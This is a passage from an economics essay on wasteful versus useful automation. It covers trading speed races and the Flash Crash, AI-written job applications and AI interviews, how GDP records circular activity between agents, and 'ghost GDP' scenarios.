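Firms compete for the $5 billion prize, and whatever they use up trying to win it is waste. By the contest formula, six evenly matched firms would together spend five-sixths of the prize. In the London races, six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. But some of their spending goes to exchanges for fast data and space beside the exchanges' computers. Much of that is a transfer, like a marketplace's fee, and it gives exchanges the same reason to keep the rivalry going.

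Slower traders lose too. The six firms took about 80% of what changed hands in races but had offered only 42% of it, so much of their profit came from firms outside the group. Those firms protect themselves by charging a wider spread. On a £10,000 trade in 2015, an investor paid just over £3 to trade immediately, and about 50p of that was due to races. Aquilina and colleagues think this cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement, though it matters to large investors. It also prevents some trades that were barely worth making.

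### Passing contracts around in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market fell and quickly recovered, an event known as the Flash Crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 stock index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Over the next 13 minutes, the E-mini's price fell 5.1%.

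Fast traders bought some of these contracts at first, but they do not normally hold many for long. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts, out of more than 15,000, that traded extremely often and held very few contracts. These accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

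With few other buyers around, the fast traders began selling to each other. The official report on the crash, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, called this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds the traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This trading made the market look busier than it was, although it was not self-dealing, because the traders were separate and each risked its own money. Under the 9% rule, every 1,000 contracts that fast traders traded among themselves would have raised the selling program's sales target for the next minute by 90 contracts, even though no new buyer had appeared. Trading volume, like the x402 payment counts, was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy.

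At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level.

People disagree about how much blame the fast traders deserve. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could, and sold contracts as buyers were disappearing. The published version puts more weight on the finding that fast traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the days before. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry did not believe the official account at all.

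Buying and selling a lot while keeping little of what you buy is not wasteful in itself, since every intermediary does it. On an ordinary day, a fast trader that buys shares from one investor and sells them to another 30 seconds later saves both investors from waiting.

### Why trading still got cheaper

Automation made that service much cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, which automated the updating of its published prices. People called specialists had previously done this by hand. The exchange automated some shares before others, which let the researchers separate the effect of automated trading from other changes in the market.

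Automation narrowed the spread on large companies' shares. Firms offering to trade also lost less to better-informed traders, presumably because programs could update their offers before the prices became badly outdated. The version of the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011) adds that the published prices became more informative.

Automation has made trading cheaper for investors, even though wasteful races have taken part of the gain. Suppose a £10,000 trade cost an investor £10 when people updated prices by hand, and costs £3 now that programs do it. If 50p of the £3 comes from races, automation has saved the investor £7 but could have saved £7.50. The £10 is invented, but Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading costs fell substantially, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

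### Competing on price instead of speed

The race depends on a rule that an exchange could change. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, then processes them together at a single price.

In the example with the 1,000 shares, the firm now has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about once in 10,000 intervals. If the firm misses the deadline, the five rivals have to outbid each other, which pushes the price from £10.00 towards £10.05, so the firm gets nearly what its shares are worth.

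Programs can still update prices and match buyers with sellers in a market that uses batch auctions, so investors keep the benefits of automation. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that getting rid of the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Trades would be delayed by up to a tenth of a second, which few investors would notice. A batch auction would not stop people profiting from information that only they have, such as the secret weather forecast in Hirshleifer's example, because other traders wouldn't know to bid.

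Kirilenko and colleagues also favour changing how the market works, and suggest more use of short trading pauses followed by an auction. They oppose taxes and fees on fast traders because they expect those traders to pass the cost on to everyone else. That is a reasonable objection to fees on useful trading. A fee only on failed attempts to trade at an outdated price would be harder to pass on, but firms could avoid some of it by sending fewer messages and racing just as hard with each one.

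Markets for AI agents could also compare offers in batches. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated restaurant market, the first offer usually won. If each customer's assistant waited ten seconds and then compared all the offers, a restaurant would gain almost nothing from a faster computer, and better dinners would win more often. The assistant would still have to compare dinners well, which is harder than comparing share prices.

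### What happened to cover letters

Employers used to be able to learn something about applicants from tailored job applications because writing one took effort. Suppose sending one raises an applicant's expected earnings by $2. A good programmer understands the job quickly and writes the application in $1 worth of time, while a weak one would need $3 worth. Only the good programmer sends one, so the employer can tell who is good even if the application itself contains no useful information.

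Economists call this a *signal*. If AI cuts the cost to 1 cent for both applicants, both send a tailored letter and the employer can no longer tell them apart. But neither can safely stop, because a generic letter would now look careless.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether this happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job, for example whether the applicant had clearly read the description. They gave no credit for tailoring to applications that were nearly identical to another by the same person. For most applicants, the platform also recorded the time between opening the job post and applying.

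Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored applications, and those who put in more effort were more likely to do the job well if hired. Employers seemed to know this. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the application helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers were willing to pay more for evidence that the applicant had engaged with the job, but not for good grammar or a professional tone.

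By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a better score no longer predicted whether the person would complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Employers seriously considered about 12 before and 17 after, so the number they probably never considered rose from about 17 to 46. They filled almost the same share of jobs as before.

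The average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but the number of applications rose so much that applicants may have spent more time in total. Multiplying the two gives about 43 minutes per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. This estimate is rough because many applications had no usable timing, and some of those probably came from automated tools. The number of applications may also have grown for reasons other than AI. But the estimate fits the idea that making each attempt easier need not reduce rivals' total effort.

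### How much the lost signal costs

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written applications from the model. Employers in the model had to choose using bids and public information such as reviews, which were very weak indicators of ability.

| Outcome in the simulation | Change without written signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | Down 19% |
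| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% |
| Average wages | Down 5% |
| Workers' total surplus | Down 4% |
| Employers' total surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined surplus | Down 1% |

The able workers lose out partly because they tend to charge more. If they can't show they are worth it, they lose jobs to cheaper and weaker applicants. Employers get worse work on average but also pay less for it, so they end up about even.

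The combined loss is small considering how many jobs go to different people, partly because workers in the simulation no longer spend effort writing applications. Applicants always used cover letters to compete with each other, but the letters also helped employers judge them. AI removed much of that benefit along with the effort.

The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024. It assumes that written applications carry no information, but employers that year were still willing to pay something for a tailored one. It also gives employers no replacement for them, such as a short paid test. And the jobs were small coding projects on one website, so the results may not carry over to careers where employers check references and meet people.

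### When employers use AI too

An employer with 63 applications has good reason to let a model read them. Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to prefer descriptions written by models. If models that screen applications have a similar preference, an applicant who writes her own letter will be at a disadvantage even if hers is more informative.

Applicants and employers could also let their agents talk to each other. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) simulated this with artificial résumés. Replacing a model's single reading of each résumé with a conversation between the two agents affected which applications passed more than it affected how many passed. Some applications that passed did not pass when the researchers ran the same procedure again.

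If the result depends partly on luck, applying twice improves an applicant's chances, and a second application takes almost no effort with an agent. The employer would then have even more applications to process. The simulation had no real candidates and no record of how anyone performed at work, so we don't know whether the conversations led to better or worse hires.

Employers can instead ask for something that still takes a person's time. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which 4,323 people applied for four jobs and were all invited to an AI interview. Only 1,108 completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. According to the study, finishing it may itself show that someone wants the job. This could restore some of the information that cover letters have lost, at least until applicants can send an AI in their place.

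But producing that information took those 1,108 people around 650 hours of interviews, for four jobs. No employer would pay staff to interview so many applicants, but an AI interviewer costs little and the employer doesn't pay for the applicants' time. The burden of having too much to read, which now falls on employers, could therefore be replaced by applicants having too many interviews.

### Interviews that find out more

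The best evidence that AI can improve hiring comes from call centres in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

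Recruiters offered jobs to 8.70% of applicants in the human group and 9.73% in the AI group, a rise of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that uses newer figures from the experiment, reports an 18% rise in retention.

Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. If the offer rate were higher only because recruiters were more generous to people they hadn't interviewed themselves, we would expect the extra hires to leave sooner. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

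The likely explanation is that the AI interviews gave recruiters better information. The AI covered more of the required topics, and its interviews varied less than those of dozens of different recruiters, which made applicants easier to compare. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when an AI had done the interviewing, so they were not relying on the interviews blindly.

Most applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI, and applicants in the AI and human groups rated the experience about equally. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. But 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems.

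Among successful applicants interviewed remotely, the whole hiring process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. The median time between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters took longer to review conversations they had not been part of.

Nor did it necessarily save much money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country, against $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI interview, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price the firm would need 8,475 interviews to recover the set-up cost, and at the highest price it never would. In a high-wage country, where they put a human interview at $6.37, the AI would pay for itself much sooner. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.)

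The overall gain may be smaller than the 12% rise in offers. If a call centre has 100 vacancies, interviewing all its applicants by AI won't create another 12 vacancies. Applicants in the AI group may have taken some jobs that people in the human group would otherwise have got. Better retention is a more reliable gain, because when a worker stays, the employer doesn't have to train a replacement and the worker doesn't have to look for another job, though a month is a short time to measure it over.

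### If every rival had the same tool

One way to tell useful automation from wasteful is to ask what would happen if all rivals got it at once. When every trading firm could update its prices by computer, investors paid less to trade. But if every firm became another 10 millionths of a second faster, the same races would take place and investors would gain almost nothing.

The same question applies to hiring. If every applicant uses a model to polish their cover letter, no one gains an advantage and employers learn less from the letters. More consistent interviews can still help employers learn which applicants suit which jobs, even when every employer uses them. Automation is useful when it makes a service cheaper or produces information that improves a decision, and wasteful when it only helps someone get ahead of others.

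The same firm or program often does both useful and wasteful trading, so it would be a mistake to label the whole firm or program as one or the other. The six leading firms won most of the London races, but they had also offered 42% of what was traded in them. Banning fast traders would end the races but also remove this service, which a batch auction would preserve.

A hiring platform could limit each person to, say, ten applications a week. Applicants would then have a reason to choose jobs that suited them, and employers could again learn something from the fact that a person had applied. People who write badly, or in a second language, could still get help from AI.

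## What GDP would and would not record

Agents that race each other to trade shares or send each other one-cent payments produce an enormous number of transactions. Most of these would not add to GDP (gross domestic product), the total value a country produces in a year, because GDP leaves out whatever one firm buys from another and uses up.

### Why most circular payments cancel out

Suppose a farm buys nothing and sells wheat to a mill for $100, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $150, and the bakery sells bread to households for $200.

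| Seller | Sales | Inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Mill | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Bakery | $200 | $150 | $50 |
| Total | $450 | $250 | $200 |

Sales come to $450, but GDP is $200. Statisticians can reach that number by adding up the value added at each stage, or by counting only final demand, which here is household spending on bread. If a dozen dealers' agents each bought the flour for $150 and resold it at the same price on its way to the bakery, total sales would rise to $2,250, but GDP would still be $200.

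Suppose one person controls two firms and has each pay the other $100 ten thousand times for data that neither needs. Each firm sells $1 million and buys $1 million, so total sales are $2 million and value added is zero. Final demand is also zero, because nobody outside the two firms bought anything. The x402 loops would mostly cancel out in the same way.

Real costs don't change this result. If the payments use $500 of electricity, the power company's value added rises by $500 and the two firms' value added falls by $500. The loss is whatever else people could have done with the electricity. If it would have heated homes, GDP is $500 lower than it could have been, but the figures don't show why.

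The international rules for these calculations are the System of National Accounts, or SNA, which the United Nations updated in 2025. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), which prepared the update, recommended counting a platform's output as the fees it charges. A marketplace that takes 2% of $1 million in trades between agents therefore has an output of $20,000. If its customers are firms, that $20,000 counts only as an input to their production.

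*Gross output* is easier to inflate than GDP because it includes sales between firms, like the $450 in the bread example. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's gross output, but that AI's effect on productivity across the economy has been small so far.

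### Where circular activity can still count

The payments between the two firms cancel out only if the buyer uses up what it bought. Anything that lasts more than a year counts as investment. If each $100 payment bought a newly made dataset, and the buyer recorded it as a lasting asset, the same payments would add $2 million to measured GDP. Statisticians are supposed to value things at what independent parties would pay, so they could reject these prices, but first they would have to discover that one person controls both firms.

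The 2025 SNA counts more data production in GDP. *2025 SNA* (Singh, 2024) explains that the previous rules treated databases as assets but not the information in them. Under the new rules, data that a firm produces for its own use count as investment if they are digital, and statisticians value them at what they cost to produce. For practical reasons, this includes data that will be useless within a year. If two bicycle shops each spend $30,000 a year recording the other's prices in a database, they add $60,000 to GDP, even if neither gains a customer. Countries don't have to follow the SNA, so the effect will depend on which ones adopt the change and when.

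GDP also treats software differently depending on whether a firm subscribes to it or develops it. A shop that pays $1,000 a month for a bargaining agent is normally buying a service, which counts as an input. A shop that spends $12,000 developing its own agent is investing, which adds $12,000 to GDP. The two agents may do the same work and cancel each other out.

Training a model can also count as investment, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). Money can therefore go in a circle and still add to GDP. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of shares in an AI company, which spends the $100 renting the cloud company's computers to train a model. Buying the shares adds nothing to GDP, but the training adds $100. The paper notes that Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud.

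This arrangement differs from the two firms trading useless data, because the cloud company has separate owners and the AI company ends up with a model. The training may have been well worth $100. But GDP includes the $100 in the year of the training, before anyone knows whether the model will be very useful.

Circular activity by governments can add to GDP because statisticians value public services at cost when they have no market price, as many do not. To adapt Turner's example of tax accountants and tax officials, suppose households spend $10 million on agents that find new deductions, and the tax office spends $10 million on agents that reject them. Everyone pays the same tax as before, but GDP is $20 million higher, half of it household consumption and half government consumption. If firms had bought the agents that find deductions, those agents would have counted as inputs, and GDP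 would have risen by only the tax office's $10 million.

Households competing only with each other can also raise GDP. If 1,000 households each pay $20 a month for an agent that competes for restaurant tables, they add $240,000 a year to GDP without adding any tables. National accountants count this spending because households chose it. That is sensible for bread, but many of these households may be paying only because the others do. As more people buy personal agents, this could become a common way for GDP to include spending on competition that cancels out.

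### Advertising and rivalry between firms

When a firm spends money to compete with rivals, it normally buys an input. The helmet maker's $100 of advertising is income for the platforms and publishers and a cost for the helmet maker, so it adds nothing to GDP by itself. This is true of both the $90 spent on views by people and the $10 spent on views by bots.

The waste still makes somebody poorer. If the two bicycle shops that waste $50 a day rewriting their listings keep their prices the same, their profits fall by $50. If they raise prices to recover the money, customers pay $50 more for the same bicycles. GDP in current dollars then rises by $50, but real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes, stays the same.

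The 2025 SNA's drafters proposed to treat advertising differently, by counting *marketing assets*, such as a well-known brand, as something that firms produce. Baer's *Measuring Marketing Assets Compilation Guide* proposes a definition based on what a company has spent on advertising and promotion. According to the IMF, conceptual and practical concerns kept the UN Statistical Commission from agreeing to the change in 2024. If the commission had agreed, the helmet maker's spending on bots could have counted as investment in its brand.

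The rejected proposal had a reasonable motive, since a good reputation can help a firm for years and may help customers choose. But it would have been hard to distinguish that benefit from the effect of advertising that only wins customers from a rival. The new rules encourage countries to publish separate accounts that include marketing assets, so some countries may still produce the figures.

### Equipment that wears out quickly

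GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract the value that buildings and machines lose as they wear out. This matters for AI because much of its equipment lasts only a few years. Suppose a country has $100 million of servers and replaces a quarter of them each year with new, domestically made ones. GDP would then include $25 million of investment every year, although the country would never have more servers than it started with.

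*Net domestic product* subtracts that $25 million, along with the value of natural resources used up, such as ore from a mine. The replacement servers then add nothing to the total, leaving only what the servers do for their users. The 2025 SNA makes growth in net domestic product the preferred measure of economic growth in principle, to be used alongside GDP.

Net figures also remove much of the problem with data. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts expects the extra depreciation to cancel most of the extra investment that the new rules create (*Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group*, 2024). For the bicycle shops, the result depends on how long statisticians assume a price list stays useful. If they assume one year, depreciation is $60,000 a year and the lists add nothing to the net figure. If they assume five years and spread the cost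 evenly, depreciation is $12,000 in the first year and reaches $60,000 only in the fifth.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to raise net income much less than gross income over the long run, because their owners have to replace equipment so often, but they don't conclude that the centres are a bad investment. A rack of advanced AI chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. It rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year or less.

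High rents show that somebody wants the computing power, but not that people benefit from it. The customer might be a company that trains models, or one whose agents mostly try to outbid other agents. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how much computing goes to final users and how much to firms as an input. They assume that a large share goes to final users, but they count training new models as a final use, along with selling chatbot subscriptions to the public.

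Net domestic product can't identify closed production either. In the steel example, it would leave out the 100 robots built to replace old ones, but it would include the 20 extra robots, even if no person ever got any steel.

### How little data centres have added to American GDP

Investment is the easiest way for machine-to-machine activity to enter GDP, and the United States is investing heavily in AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

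The effect on GDP was much smaller, because imports accounted for about 1 of the 1.3 percentage points. When an American company imports a $100 server, investment rises by $100, but statisticians also subtract $100 for imports. The server adds to GDP in the countries where it was made.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found that the construction and equipment had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom, which encouraged people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

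Furman stresses that this is only one model. The result also depends on his assumption that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. Trade data suggest the share could be higher, which would make the effect even smaller. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks have begun to appear but are "debatable and not large".

The 0.3% therefore measures how much the spending has increased American production, not how useful the data centres are. If American factories had made the same servers, the figure would have been much higher, but the servers would have done the same work. In world GDP, imports and exports cancel out, so all of the investment counts.

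### More code, but not more use

Software developers leave detailed public records of their work, so researchers can trace AI's output closer to its intended users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

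The tools included autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task by themselves. Together, they raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases, meaning versions packaged for people to use, by 30%. The gap between the increases in code and in releases was even wider for agents working alongside a developer, which raised the number of lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

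Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review code and decide what to release. In their model, AI's work and human work are poor substitutes, so even unlimited automatically generated code would increase releases by only a limited amount unless AI also took over more of the later steps.

They then looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall, although SourceForge changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them found almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. They also couldn't measure software that companies write for themselves, where some of the largest gains could be.

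GDP would do little to settle the question. Statisticians generally value software that a firm writes for its own use by what it cost to produce. So a firm's recorded investment in dollars doesn't change if agents let it write three times as much useful software for the same money, but it doubles if the firm spends twice as much on software that nobody opens.

### When people gain and GDP falls

GDP can also miss real gains from agents. The older bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. Without agents, they might trade through a dealer, who pays the seller $45, charges the buyer $65 and uses the $20 difference to cover the shop's costs. The buyer and seller would then gain $5 each.

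GDP includes only the dealer's $20, because the bicycle was already counted in the year it was made. If two agents arrange the sale for $1 each, the buyer and seller gain $28 between them instead of $10, an improvement of $18. GDP falls by the same amount, because it includes only the $2 they paid for the agents. For second-hand goods, GDP counts part of the cost of making the deal but not the gain from it.

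GDP need not stay lower. If the dealer's staff start repairing bicycles and customers pay $20 for the repairs, GDP ends up $2 higher than at the start. But if the staff can't find other work, they lose income even though there is an $18 gain. Eurostat (2022) points out that digital technology can remove firms from a chain, as when travellers book directly, or add new ones, such as platforms. Total value added may stay the same either way.

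Time saved at home is even harder to see in the accounts. The hours someone would have spent reading listings would have been unpaid, so GDP would not have included them. She may prefer to spend that time with her children, but GDP doesn't include that either.

Free services cause a similar problem. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of a digital good can fall almost to zero while its benefit is immense. If a household replaces a $200 visit to an accountant with a free chatbot, it spends $200 less on accountants. It can spend that money on something else, so total spending may not fall, but GDP still doesn't include the free advice. The 2025 SNA leaves valuing free services to optional extra accounts.

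### Putting a price on free services

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have tried to measure these benefits by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up a service. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers put the median at $17,530 a year for search engines and $3,648 for digital maps. Most people pay nothing for either. The researchers later proposed GDP-B, a measure that would add such benefits to the usual accounts.

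Collis and Brynjolfsson used the same approach for AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They found that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024.

No one could collect these sums as money. They may also be too high, because people usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and most answers in such surveys are hypothetical. Even if $97 billion is several times too high, AI gave people billions of dollars of benefit that GDP did not include.

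A harder problem is that adding up people's answers can overstate the benefit when agents compete. Each of the 1,000 households with a restaurant agent might want $20 a month to give it up while the others keep theirs, which adds up to a benefit of $20,000 a month. But if they all gave up their agents, they would get as many tables in total as before and could save the subscription fee. Researchers could test for this by also asking how much people would want if everyone else gave up the same service. If the amounts were much lower, that would suggest that much of the benefit came from beating other people.

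### What to measure as well as GDP

National accountants have long warned against using GDP as a measure of wellbeing, as a draft chapter of the new rules from the United Nations acknowledges. Several other figures would help to separate useful trade between agents from circular trade, though each has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it would help to show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption, adjusted for prices | Whether more goods and services reach people | Agents that households buy only to compete with each other |
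| Time spent on shopping, searching and paperwork | Unpaid effort that agents save | Whether people wanted the free time or lost their jobs |
| Health | Gains that people feel, whatever they cost | Whether agents caused the change |
| Net domestic product | Growth beyond replacing worn-out equipment | Machines that only ever make more machines |
| Share of sales that ends with a person | Loops that never reach anyone | Loops hidden inside a broad industry |

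Households' share of all sales can be misleading, because a long chain would lower it almost as much as a loop would. In the bread example, households' $200 is 44% of all sales. With the dozen flour dealers, the share falls to 9%, although households get the same bread.

It is better to follow each firm's output to see where it ends up. All of the farm's wheat ends up in bread that a household buys, however many dealers handle it, while none of the data that the two firms sell each other reaches anyone else. Statisticians can trace output through the economy using the tables they already publish of what each industry buys from the others. But the tables cover whole industries, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that AI is usually hidden inside larger categories such as software and computer services. The tables would not show two data companies selling to each other. Statisticians or tax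 authorities could find the loop in the firms' own records if they could match each sale to its buyer.

None of this would show whether households can afford what the economy produces. Some writers call output that raises GDP without raising people's incomes "ghost GDP." The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) proposes publishing household disposable income, adjusted to include free or cheap services such as schooling, alongside GDP. It also proposes comparing the incomes of the richer and poorer halves of households, since total income could rise even if one half gained nothing.

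## Whether people would receive the income from machine output

The idea of "ghost GDP" spread in February 2026 through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. CitriniResearch, the investment research firm that published it, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% in under two years, even though AI has worked better than expected.

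The trouble starts with ordinary cost-cutting. A company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its output doesn't fall, and its profits rise. But the people it laid off spend less, so firms that sell to households lose business, and they protect their profits by replacing staff with AI too. One product manager goes from a $180,000 salary to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. People like her also push down the pay of existing drivers.

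Personal agents make this worse by saving their users money. They cancel forgotten subscriptions, compare every price and avoid card fees by paying in stablecoins. The firms that relied on that revenue then lay off staff too.

In CitriniResearch's scenario, GDP looks healthy for a while. Some of it is "ghost GDP", meaning production that statisticians count but that brings ordinary households no money to spend. Machines do the office work, but they don't buy holidays or restaurant meals. Workers' share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Real GDP has started to fall by the spring of 2027, so even in this scenario, output does not keep growing for long without customers.

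### A formula for ghost GDP

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) formally models the same argument. It defines ghost GDP as the growth of real output minus the growth of workers' total income. If output grows by 4% and total pay by 1%, ghost GDP is 3%. The output can be entirely real. Ghost GDP is positive whenever workers' share of income falls, whatever the cause.

A lower share for workers can weaken demand because owners spend less of each extra dollar. In Chen's model, workers spend 85 cents of it and owners spend 15 cents. If *s* is workers' share of income,

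consumption ÷ output = 0.85*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*)

When workers' share of income falls from 56% to 46%, the share of output that people consume falls from 54% to 47%. Output would have to grow by about 15% to keep total consumption the same.

The 15-cent figure is deliberately severe. Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for owners, and at 35 cents output would have to grow by only 9%. The higher figure also fits today's economy better, since American households consume about 68% of GDP and the formula gives 63% at 35 cents and 54% at 15 cents.

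Chen then adds a feedback loop in which weak demand pushes firms to automate faster, while AI also creates some new jobs. In 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the typical result was benign because new jobs made up for lost ones, but demand fell short by more than 30% in about 14% of the simulations. This share depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose, so it is not the probability of a crisis. With rapid AI progress and no government response, consumption fell by 5% to 12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

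Chen also tries to prove how fast AI must improve before the loop runs out of control, but the proof's formula implies that replacing workers faster makes their share of income more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes. The model is more useful for showing that the assumptions that matter most are how fast AI improves and how fast new jobs appear.

### Where the money goes

Demand can continue even if machines buy nothing. The money a firm earns from sales, after paying other firms for inputs, goes to workers as pay, to lenders as interest, to the government as tax or to owners as profit. Statisticians call the national total *gross domestic income*, which by definition equals GDP, apart from measurement errors.

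Suppose an insurance office sells $10 million of services a year, pays $8 million in wages and keeps $2 million as profit. It then replaces all its staff with an AI service that costs $1 million. If its prices and sales stay the same, its profit rises to $9 million. Of the $8 million that staff used to earn, $7 million now goes to the office's owners and $1 million to the AI company and its suppliers. GDP is unchanged, and all of it is still somebody's income.

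The owners might spend the extra $7 million on themselves, in which case the output would serve fewer, richer people. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas gives an example in which the owners don't want everything the machines can make. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and no owner wants more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so the machines don't make the rest.

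Real owners can probably think of more things to want. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that rapid progress would create goods too attractive to resist, and that even someone who stayed at home growing vegetables might buy better seeds. This is a good argument that people with money would keep spending, but the island's workers would still have no money.

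The owners might instead invest the $7 million in more machines. That would be ordinary saving if people eventually used the results, and closed production if they never did. If the steel firms reinvested everything, their human shareholders' income would rise on paper every year, but they would never receive any steel. Closed production is therefore possible even though all output is somebody's income.

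The owners might also leave the money idle, with nobody borrowing it to spend. Some goods then go unsold. National accounts count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so GDP may not fall at first, but firms soon cut production. Interest rates would normally fall and encourage people to borrow the savings, but rates can fall only so far.

Imas works through a case in which savings never become investment. People spend a fixed $38 between them, plus 90 cents of each dollar that workers earn and 20 cents of each dollar that owners earn. When workers get 60% of income, people spend an average of 62 cents per dollar on top of the fixed amount, so output settles at

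38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = $100

Now AI cuts workers' share to 5%, and lower prices raise the fixed spending to $40. The average falls to 23.5 cents, and output settles at

40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ $52

Output falls by almost half even though the economy could produce far more than before.

This result depends mostly on the assumption about savings. With the same $40 of fixed spending, output would shrink as soon as workers' share dropped below about 57%. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the actual share in the United States fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to about 53% in 2026, yet the economy grew a great deal over those years. Much of what owners saved must have paid for investment or for other people's spending. Imas accepts that savings normally do this, and concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, though it could make growth slower than many forecasts suggest.

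Too little saving could also be a problem. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces wages, so workers save less and the economy's stock of capital gradually shrinks. People who already own capital benefit, but later generations end up poorer.

### Lower prices and higher taxes

*2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses the same accounting to argue against CitriniResearch. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. That is true, but it only rules out a long boom without buyers, and CitriniResearch's boom ends in recession. The accounting also doesn't show which kind of spending rises, so a boom made up entirely of new servers would satisfy it.

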